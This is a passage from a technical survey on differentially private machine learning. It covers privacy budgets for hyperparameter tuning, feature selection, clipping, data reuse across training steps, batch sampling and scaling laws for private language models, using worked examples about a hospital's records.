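Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, used this approach for the ordinary private classifiers that they compared with their own model. They divided each dataset into 67% for training, 13% for validation and 20% for testing, and tried four learning rates. The budget works out as follows:

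| Step | Records | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Train and score each of four candidates | 67% for training, 13% for scoring | 0.25μ each, if shared equally |
| All four candidates together | the same 80% | 0.5μ |
| Train the final model with the winning learning rate | the combined 80% | 0.87μ |
| Total | 80% | μ |

Parallel composition applies only within one candidate, whose training and scoring use separate records. The four candidates reuse the same records, so their privacy losses add up. The last run reuses the records from both sets, so it needs its own budget, and the squares of the two budgets sum to 1 (0.5² + 0.87² ≈ 1).

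The final model loses very little, because a budget of 0.87μ raises its privacy term by 15% and the model trains on every record that the hospital did not keep for testing. The next table compares the approaches for ten candidates, with the same A and B as before and a total budget of 1. It leaves out the privacy budget used for scoring and the risk of picking the wrong setting, and it treats a share of ε like the same share of μ.

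| Method | Records per model | Budget per model | Excess risk, 10,000 records | Excess risk, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed setting, no tuning | all | 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| Separate part for each candidate | 1/11 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| All candidates on all records, ε adds | all | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.132 |
| All candidates on all records, GDP | all | 0.32 | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| Random stopping at 3ε | all | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.062 |
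| Half of μ to choose, then train again | all | 0.87 | 0.011 | 0.043 |

The weak point of training again is the ranking of candidate settings. Alrawajfeh and colleagues capped each record's validation loss at 5 and added noise to the average. Of 10,000 records, 1,280 are for validation. At μ = 1, the noise on each candidate's loss has a standard deviation of 0.016, which is small. At μ = 0.05, the strictest level they tested, it is 0.31, almost half the loss from random guessing between two classes (0.69), so the choice of learning rate would be close to random.

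The winning setting may also not be the best one for the final run, because the candidates train with more noise than the final model and the best setting depends on the amount of noise, as it did on the income data.

### Choosing features

Feature selection, which means dropping the inputs that help least, matters more in private learning because every extra feature adds noise. Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala studied it in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, the 2014 paper whose data-splitting experiment was about as accurate as always predicting the most common class. They classified tweets, text messages and news articles, using one feature for each word. The tweet dataset had 32,935 features but only 7,304 records.

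They blamed the failure on choosing the words from one set of records and training on another, because the chosen words were wrong for the training set. This sampling error is severe when there are more features than records. Selecting words on all the records with part of the budget instead reduced misclassification by 10% to 15%, even though the classifier then had less budget and more noise.

The simplest score, the number of records that contain a word, worked as well as any. It has a sensitivity of 1, so it needs little noise. Information gain is usually the better measure without privacy, but its sensitivity grows with log n, and the added noise caused useless words to be selected. Keeping at most ten words from each message discarded data but still raised accuracy, because it limited how much one message could change the result.

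Part of the paper's evidence is unsound because its best method, private threshold testing, is not differentially private. The method adds noise to the cut-off but not to the scores. Suppose two words each appear in 10 messages. The method keeps both or drops both, wherever the cut-off falls. If one more message contains only the first word, the counts are 11 and 10, and a cut-off between them keeps only the first. Anyone who sees that result knows the extra message is in the data.

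The data-splitting experiment used this method, so its result is mainly of historical interest. The paper's other two selection methods add noise to the scores or to clusters of features, and their gains do not depend on the flawed step.

### Data ranges and clipping thresholds

Private range finding uses a little of the privacy budget to estimate a suitable cap on hospital bills before averaging them, since the hospital can't use the largest bill on file as the cap. The hospital can run the noisy binary search that conformal methods use to find their threshold, but search for the 99th percentile of the bills.

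Suppose the search takes ten steps and the hospital gives it μ = 0.1 out of a total of 1. Each step counts the bills below some amount with noise of about 32 patients, or 0.3% of the 10,000. The main analysis keeps μ = 0.995. To get the same relative noise by splitting the data, the hospital would have to set aside 1,000 records and search them at μ = 1. The main analysis would then lose 10% of its records instead of 0.5% of its budget, and the cap would be less reliable because it was chosen from a smaller sample.

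Adaptive clipping does the same for the clipping length C in DP-SGD, where the right value changes as the gradients shrink during training. At each step, the algorithm:

1. counts how many gradients in the batch are shorter than C,
2. adds noise to the count,
3. lowers C a little if the noisy share is above a target such as one half, and raises it if the share is below.

If 80% of the gradients are shorter than C, a typical rule multiplies C by e^(−0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5)), which lowers it by 6%. Using 1% of each step's μ² to count the gradients shorter than C raises the noise on the gradients by only 0.5%. With a batch of 256 and μ = 1 per step, the noise on the count is about 10 records, or 4 percentage points. This noise changes C by less than 1% per step, and the errors partly cancel over many steps.

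Another approach, automatic clipping, removes the need to choose a clipping threshold. It rescales every record's gradient to the same length, so changing the threshold would have the same effect as changing the learning rate. The drawback is that a record the model already predicts well affects the update as much as one it predicts badly.

Standardising the columns of a table (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) also uses private data. Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested a private version on five datasets, with a total privacy budget of μ = 0.4 for preprocessing and prediction. They asked a language model to propose a range for each column from the dataset's public description, without showing it any records. On four of the five datasets, these ranges gave about the same accuracy as the true minimum and maximum. The method suits tables with few columns, because 100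 columns require publishing 200 means and variances, and one patient's record can affect them all.

### Settings that use no budget

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested tuning on a smaller public dataset from the same population, which uses no private records or privacy budget. Such data may not exist, and Talwar points out that people often can't tune settings well on public substitutes. Alrawajfeh and colleagues chose the clipping length, batch size and number of passes on eight other datasets and kept those settings fixed. But no single learning rate worked reliably on new data, so they used half of μ to choose it.

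**Simulated data.** Alrawajfeh and colleagues propose PrivTab, a model that needs no tuning on the private records. They trained it once on millions of simulated tables, with the privacy noise included. It turns a sensitive table into a noisy summary in a single pass and predicts from it. On 33 datasets, PrivTab was more accurate than the tuned private classifiers at μ below about 0.6, and a small neural network caught up only at weaker privacy. PrivTab used 30 seconds of GPU time on the benchmark, compared with about 130 hours for the neural network and 400 hours for logistic regression. It handles only classification, and its advantage over the neural network shrinks on larger datasets.

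Tuning a small network and copying its learning rate to a large one saves computation. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) showed that the standard rule for transferring the learning rate fails in differentially private training. Clipping holds the size of the gradient signal fixed, while the noise in a layer grows with the square root of its width, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise in a wide network. Their rule keeps the ratio of noise to signal the same in both networks. With it, learning rates from small networks matched or beat individually tuned ones on image and language models.

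Copying the learning rate does not make the tuning private. If the hospital tunes the small network on its own patients, those runs count against the privacy budget, though each uses less of it than a large run. A network a quarter as wide has half the noise in each hidden layer, so the hospital must double the added noise to keep the same ratio. Each step then uses half as much μ, and four small runs together use about as much as one large run.

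**Optimisers that need less tuning.** Mohapatra and colleagues argued in 2022 for using optimisers that need less tuning when the privacy budget is small, according to *Optimal Locally Private Nonparametric Classification with Public Data* (2023). In the table for ten candidates, training them all under GDP raises the excess risk by 20% with 10,000 records and by 52% with 1,000. An optimiser that works at its default settings is the better choice if it raises the excess risk by less than that. The 2023 paper also found little research on choosing settings in the local model, where each person adds noise to their own data.

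### Tuning that the accounting leaves out

Published accuracy figures do not always include the effect of tuning privately. Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed the data-splitting procedure but did not use it for their comparisons on the income data, where they tried several regularisation weights and reported results for the one with the lowest error. Stoddard and colleagues chose their budget shares and the limit on words per message from tests on the same datasets they used for their reported results. Alrawajfeh and colleagues did account for choosing the learning rate, but in their main benchmark they standardised the columns without noise for every method. They measured the effect of standardising privately in a separate test.

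These examples don't show how common the omission is across the field, but its effect can be large. If someone trains ten models at μ = 1 each on the same records and publishes the best, the GDP composition rule guarantees only μ = 3.2. At that level, an attacker could keep both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to about 6%, compared with 31% at μ = 1.

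## Does each training step need fresh records?

A private training run doesn't need fresh records at each step. It can use every record at every step, which usually adds the least noise if the hospital has enough computing time. Fresh records make some proofs easier, and random batches save computing time.

Suppose the hospital trains a model in T gradient steps. It can split its n records into T separate blocks and use one block per step, with the full privacy budget μ for each step. It can instead use all the records at every step, which leaves each step a budget of μ/√T under GDP. Or it can draw a random batch for each step, as DP-SGD does.

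Each step averages gradients clipped to a length of at most C. The noise on that average has a standard deviation of CT/(nμ) with separate blocks and C√T/(nμ) when every step uses all the records. For n = 10,000 records, T = 10 steps, μ = 1 and C = 1, the standard deviations are 0.001 and 0.00032. With separate blocks, each average also covers only 1,000 records, so it estimates the population gradient less accurately.

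### A separate block for each step

Cai and colleagues use separate blocks to train a linear regression. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Shorten any patient's list of measurements that exceeds a fixed length.
2. Assign the records at random to T blocks, where T is proportional to log n.
3. At each step, take the next block and compute the model's prediction error for each patient in it. Cap that error and multiply it by the patient's measurements to get a gradient.
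4. Average the gradients, add enough Gaussian noise for the full (ε, δ), and update the model.

The blocks are disjoint, so the whole run satisfies (ε, δ)-DP.

The proof requires the model at each step to be independent of the records in the next block, so that the cap in step 3 can be low enough to keep the noise small without distorting the gradients. Suppose each patient has 100 measurements of typical size 1, which form a vector of length about 10, and the model's parameters are a distance of 0.5 from the true ones. If the model has never used Alice's record, its parameter error points in no particular direction relative to her measurements and typically shifts her prediction by about 0.5. If the model has already used her record, the proof cannot rule out the worst case, in which the error is aligned with her measurements and the shift is 5. Using fresh records rules this out and allows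 standard probability bounds to be applied to every block.

Using fresh records at each step makes each step's sample smaller. The statistical part of the bound on squared error is proportional to T/n, and the privacy part to (T/n)². Splitting the data into ten blocks therefore multiplies the statistical part by 10 and the privacy part by 100, while splitting the budget over ten steps would multiply the privacy part by 10 and leave the statistical part unchanged. The theorem may also require many more than ten steps, because T grows with the square of a constant that measures how unevenly the patients' measurements are spread.

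Cai and colleagues describe their result as optimal up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 records, log n is about 9, so a method can be worse than optimal by a factor of 10 or more and still meet that description. In their simulations, they ran a version that used all the data. They call this version a computational heuristic that the proof does not cover.

Xue, Lin and Yu (2026), in *Optimal estimation in private distributed functional data analysis*, use the same construction to estimate an average curve, such as blood pressure over a day, from a few readings per patient. They acknowledge that splitting the sample may lose accuracy, but prove that their error still matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors. They extend the result to several hospitals that exchange only private summaries. Their definition of privacy in that setting requires new records in every round, so their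 lower bound covers only methods that never reuse a record. A method that reuses records might have a lower error.

### One pass through the records

Until 2022, efficient private algorithms for linear regression needed about d^1.5 records to fit d parameters, while ordinary regression needs about d. For 10,000 parameters, that is a million records instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The older proofs allowed for the longest gradient any record could produce, which is of order d. Most gradients are only about √d long, so the older algorithms added far more noise than typical records required.

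Varshney, Thakurta and Jain (2022), in *(Nearly) Optimal Private Linear Regression via Adaptive Clipping*, closed most of this gap with an algorithm that passes through the shuffled records once, in small batches. Every batch is new to the model, so they can use the same independence argument. At each step, the algorithm privately estimates a length that 99% of the batch's gradients fall below, and clips the gradients to that length. As the model improves, its prediction errors shrink, so the gradients get shorter and the algorithm adds less noise.

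The excess risk, up to constants and logarithms, is

(σ²d/N) · (1 + d/(ε²N)),

where N is the number of records and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the measurements cannot predict. The term d/(ε²N) is the extra error due to privacy. With 100 parameters and 10,000 records, it adds 1% to the error at ε = 1 and doubles the error at ε = 0.1. The full bound also depends on how unevenly the measurements are spread, and Varshney and colleagues leave the best possible form of that dependence open.

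### All the records at every step

Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) showed in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* that an algorithm can reach the same dependence on d without fresh records or adaptive clipping. Their algorithm computes the gradient on every record at every step, clips at one fixed length, adds Gaussian noise and stops after about log n steps. They note that the 2021 version of Cai and colleagues' paper also used all the records at each step, but its analysis required about d^1.5 records.

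Their proof replaces independence with an exact formula for the model. If the algorithm clips nothing, gradient descent on squared error has a simple form, and the model after t steps is

least-squares fit + (I − ηS)^t · (starting model − least-squares fit) + Gaussian noise,

where η is the step size and S is the matrix of average products between pairs of measurements. The middle term shrinks quickly as t grows. Since Brown and colleagues know the whole distribution of the model, they can bound its prediction error for a patient whose record it has used many times. They find that, with high probability, no gradient is longer than about σ√d, apart from logarithmic factors. A clipping length slightly above that never takes effect, so the real algorithm behaves like the one in the formula. The privacy guarantee doesn't rely on this argument, because the algorithm still clips any gradient that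 is too long.

The theorem assumes normally distributed measurements, and all of the experiments used artificial data. With 100 records per parameter and ten steps, the error stayed constant as the number of parameters grew, while the error of AdaSSP, a popular alternative, rose. When Brown and colleagues fixed the number of parameters and increased the number of records n, the privacy error fell in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error in proportion to 1/√n, as the two-term formula predicts. They also found that the error can be lowest when the clipping length is short enough that the algorithm clips many gradients, which the theorem does not allow. The reduction in noise can outweigh the distortion from clipping.

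### Why one pass can still reach the optimal rate

An algorithm that uses each record once and adds separate noise at every step can do very badly. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 steps with one patient in each. Every gradient needs noise with a standard deviation of C/μ, as much as if the patients had added it themselves in the local model. For C = μ = 1, the noise averaged over the run has a standard deviation of 0.01, 100 times the 0.0001 from using all the records at every step.

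Feldman and colleagues avoid this loss by adding noise only a few times. Their algorithm Phased-SGD splits 10,000 records into 14 phases of 5,000, 2,500, 1,250 and so on. In each phase, it:

1. starts from the previous phase's model,
2. runs ordinary gradient descent once through that phase's records, without noise,
3. averages the models from all the steps and adds noise to the result.

Changing one record moves that average by at most 2Lη, where L is the largest gradient length and η is the step size. The step size and the noise both fall by a factor of four from one phase to the next. The noise may move the model by a quarter of D, the largest distance between two candidate models, after the first phase, and by at most about a sixteenth of D after the second. Each phase corrects most of the noise left by the previous one. The bound on the error added by each phase is half the previous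 phase's bound, so the total stays within a constant factor of the first phase's bound, with no extra logarithmic factor.

Their other algorithm, Snowball-SGD, adds noise at every step but publishes only the final model. The noise from later steps also hides the records used in earlier ones, an effect Feldman and colleagues call privacy amplification by iteration. Records used near the end have less noise added after them, so the algorithm puts them in larger batches. For 100 parameters and a privacy budget of 1, one version uses one record per step until about 400 steps before the end, then larger batches that reach 20 records in the last step. The hospital must keep the intermediate models secret. Feldman and colleagues show that even the average of these models can reveal a great deal when the final model is well protected.

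These algorithms match the best rate while using each record once, but the case for using the full sample still holds. When records are split between training and calibration, a calibration step that uses 5,000 of them gets no information about the right threshold from the other 5,000. In Phased-SGD, the second phase starts from the first phase's model, so it also benefits from the first 5,000 records. Dividing records among k steps is worse than using the full sample for each, by a factor of √k, only if each step must produce its own answer from its own share.

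Choosing to split the data or the privacy budget within training also doesn't determine which to split between training and calibration. The hospital could run Phased-SGD on all 10,000 records at μ = 0.95 and then calibrate on the same records with the remaining 0.31.

### Random batches save computing time

DP-SGD usually includes each record in a step's batch with probability q, independently of the other records. This is called Poisson sampling. The update is

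new model = old model − (η/(qn)) · (sum of clipped gradients + Cσ · standard normal noise),

where σ now stands for the amount of noise relative to the clipping length. The algorithm divides by the expected batch size, qn, because the actual size could reveal whether a patient was in the batch.

Amplification by subsampling works because an attacker who sees the result of a step doesn't know whether the step used Alice's record. For a small sampling rate q and a noise multiplier σ of at least 1, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) bounds the privacy loss of a step by a quantity of order q²/σ². *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) also emphasizes that the loss falls with the square of the sampling rate.

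In GDP terms, each step costs about q/σ, and T steps cost about q√T/σ. To stay within a total of μ, the hospital needs σ = q√T/μ. The noise on the average gradient is then

Cσ/(qn) = C√T/(nμ),

which does not contain q. A smaller batch needs less noise, but the algorithm divides that noise by fewer records, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 steps with μ = 1 and C = 1. With all 10,000 records in each step, the noise is 31.6 on the sum of the gradients and 0.0032 on their average. With batches of 1,000, the noise is about 3.2 on the sum and again 0.0032 on the average, but the smaller batch adds sampling error. If the model has 100 parameters and every gradient has a length of 1, a typical entry of a gradient is 0.1, and leaving out 90% of the patients adds an error of about 0.003 to each entry of the average. Using all the records lowers the total error per entry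 by 27%, from 0.0044 to 0.0032, but takes ten million gradient computations instead of one million. A hospital that trains a small logistic regression can easily do that many, but a company that trains a large network may not be able to.

The cancellation is only approximate, and it fails for small batches. With batches of 100, the formula gives noise of 0.32 on the sum. A step that included Alice's record would then have μ = 3.2 for her, which is almost no protection, so the noise required must be higher than the formula gives.

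Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, made this argument rigorous. They split the variance of the private gradient into a part from sampling and a part from the privacy noise, (σ/q)². The sampling part always falls as the batch grows. They proved that the noise part stops depending on q as the number of steps goes to infinity, so in that limit larger batches lower the total variance. They found numerically that with finitely many steps the noise part also falls as batches grow, and that it approaches the limit faster when ε is small.

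The effect is largest for a single step. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a step on all the records needs σ = 3.7. By the formula that Räisä and colleagues use, a step on a random tenth needs about 1.26, or 12.6 after dividing by the sampling rate q, so the average has 3.4 times as much noise with the smaller batch. Räisä and colleagues conjectured that σ/q always falls as q rises for a single step, provided that ε and q are at least 4δ, but could only check it numerically. Kalinin proved it in *Notes on Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2024). At δ = 10⁻⁵ the condition allows any sampling rate of 0.004% or more, which covers almost all the rates people use. For any finite number of steps above one, the evidence is still numerical.

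### Shuffled batches and the accounting

Many training programs shuffle the records, split them into equal batches and go through the batches in order, because this keeps the computing load steady and uses every record equally often. Privacy accountants for DP-SGD usually assume Poisson sampling instead, so the privacy guarantee they report may be wrong for such a run.

Suppose training takes 100 steps, and Poisson sampling includes each record in each step with probability 1%. A given record then has about a 37% chance of never being used, in which case an attacker cannot detect it. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass through the data. If the noise were tiny, an attacker who saw every step could detect a record nearly always under shuffling, but at most about 63% of the time under Poisson sampling. A privacy guarantee for one scheme therefore does not automatically hold for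 the other.

The safest correction is to claim no privacy benefit from random batches. Each pass then counts as one use of every record, provided that adding Alice doesn't change which batches the hospital assigns other patients to. For 100 passes at a total of μ = 1, with batches of 100, the noise on each sum must be 10 clipping lengths. Poisson sampling would need between 1 and 1.5, so this correction requires roughly seven to ten times as much noise.

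Dong, Chen and Ozgur (2025), in *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification*, propose a scheme between the two. It randomly assigns each record to exactly k of the T training steps and keeps the assignment secret. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, each record is used exactly ten times, whereas under Poisson sampling at 1% it is used ten times on average, typically varying by about three in either direction. In their Rényi analysis, the scheme's privacy amplification is similar to or stronger than that of Poisson sampling.

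### Data, budget and computing power in language models

For a large language model, computing power limits the batch size, so the developer has three budgets to balance. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the amount of data, the privacy budget and the amount of computation. They estimate computation as

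6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps.

They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Each person contributed one sequence of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so the privacy guarantee covers one sequence.

Training a separate model for every combination of the three budgets would have taken far too much compute, so McKenna and colleagues assumed that privacy and batch size affect the loss mainly through the noise on the average gradient. They kept the batch at 1,024 sequences, trained models at 18 noise levels and without noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from model size, number of steps and noise. A privacy accountant calculates the noise required for any choice of ε, dataset size and batch size, and the function then gives the expected loss.

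They found that:

- The best way to divide computation among model size, batch size and steps without privacy is far from the best way with it, even at very large ε.
- Their predicted settings use between 5 and 100 times less computation than baseline settings, for similar loss and privacy.
- The best model size is usually at least ten times smaller than it would be without privacy.
- More computation sometimes barely lowers the loss unless the developer also adds data or privacy budget.

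The formula for the noise on the average gradient, C√T/(nμ), helps explain why. With 100 million people, 10,000 steps and μ = C = 1, the noise is about one millionth for each parameter. Larger batches can bring the noise down to that level, but lowering it further requires more people, a larger μ or fewer steps.

The factor of √d from convex training may also explain why smaller models do better. In this example, the total length of the noise is about 0.003 for a model with 11 million parameters and 0.028 for one with 778 million. A larger model can represent more, but it learns from a noisier signal.

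McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed batch of 1,024 may make large batches look less useful than they are, because a larger real batch would also reduce the sampling error. Each of their runs covered less than one pass through the data, so the model was always learning from new text. When they predict results for a small dataset that a model sees many times, they therefore assume that repetition does no harm beyond the extra noise. If a model overfits the repeated text, its loss on new text will be higher than they predict.
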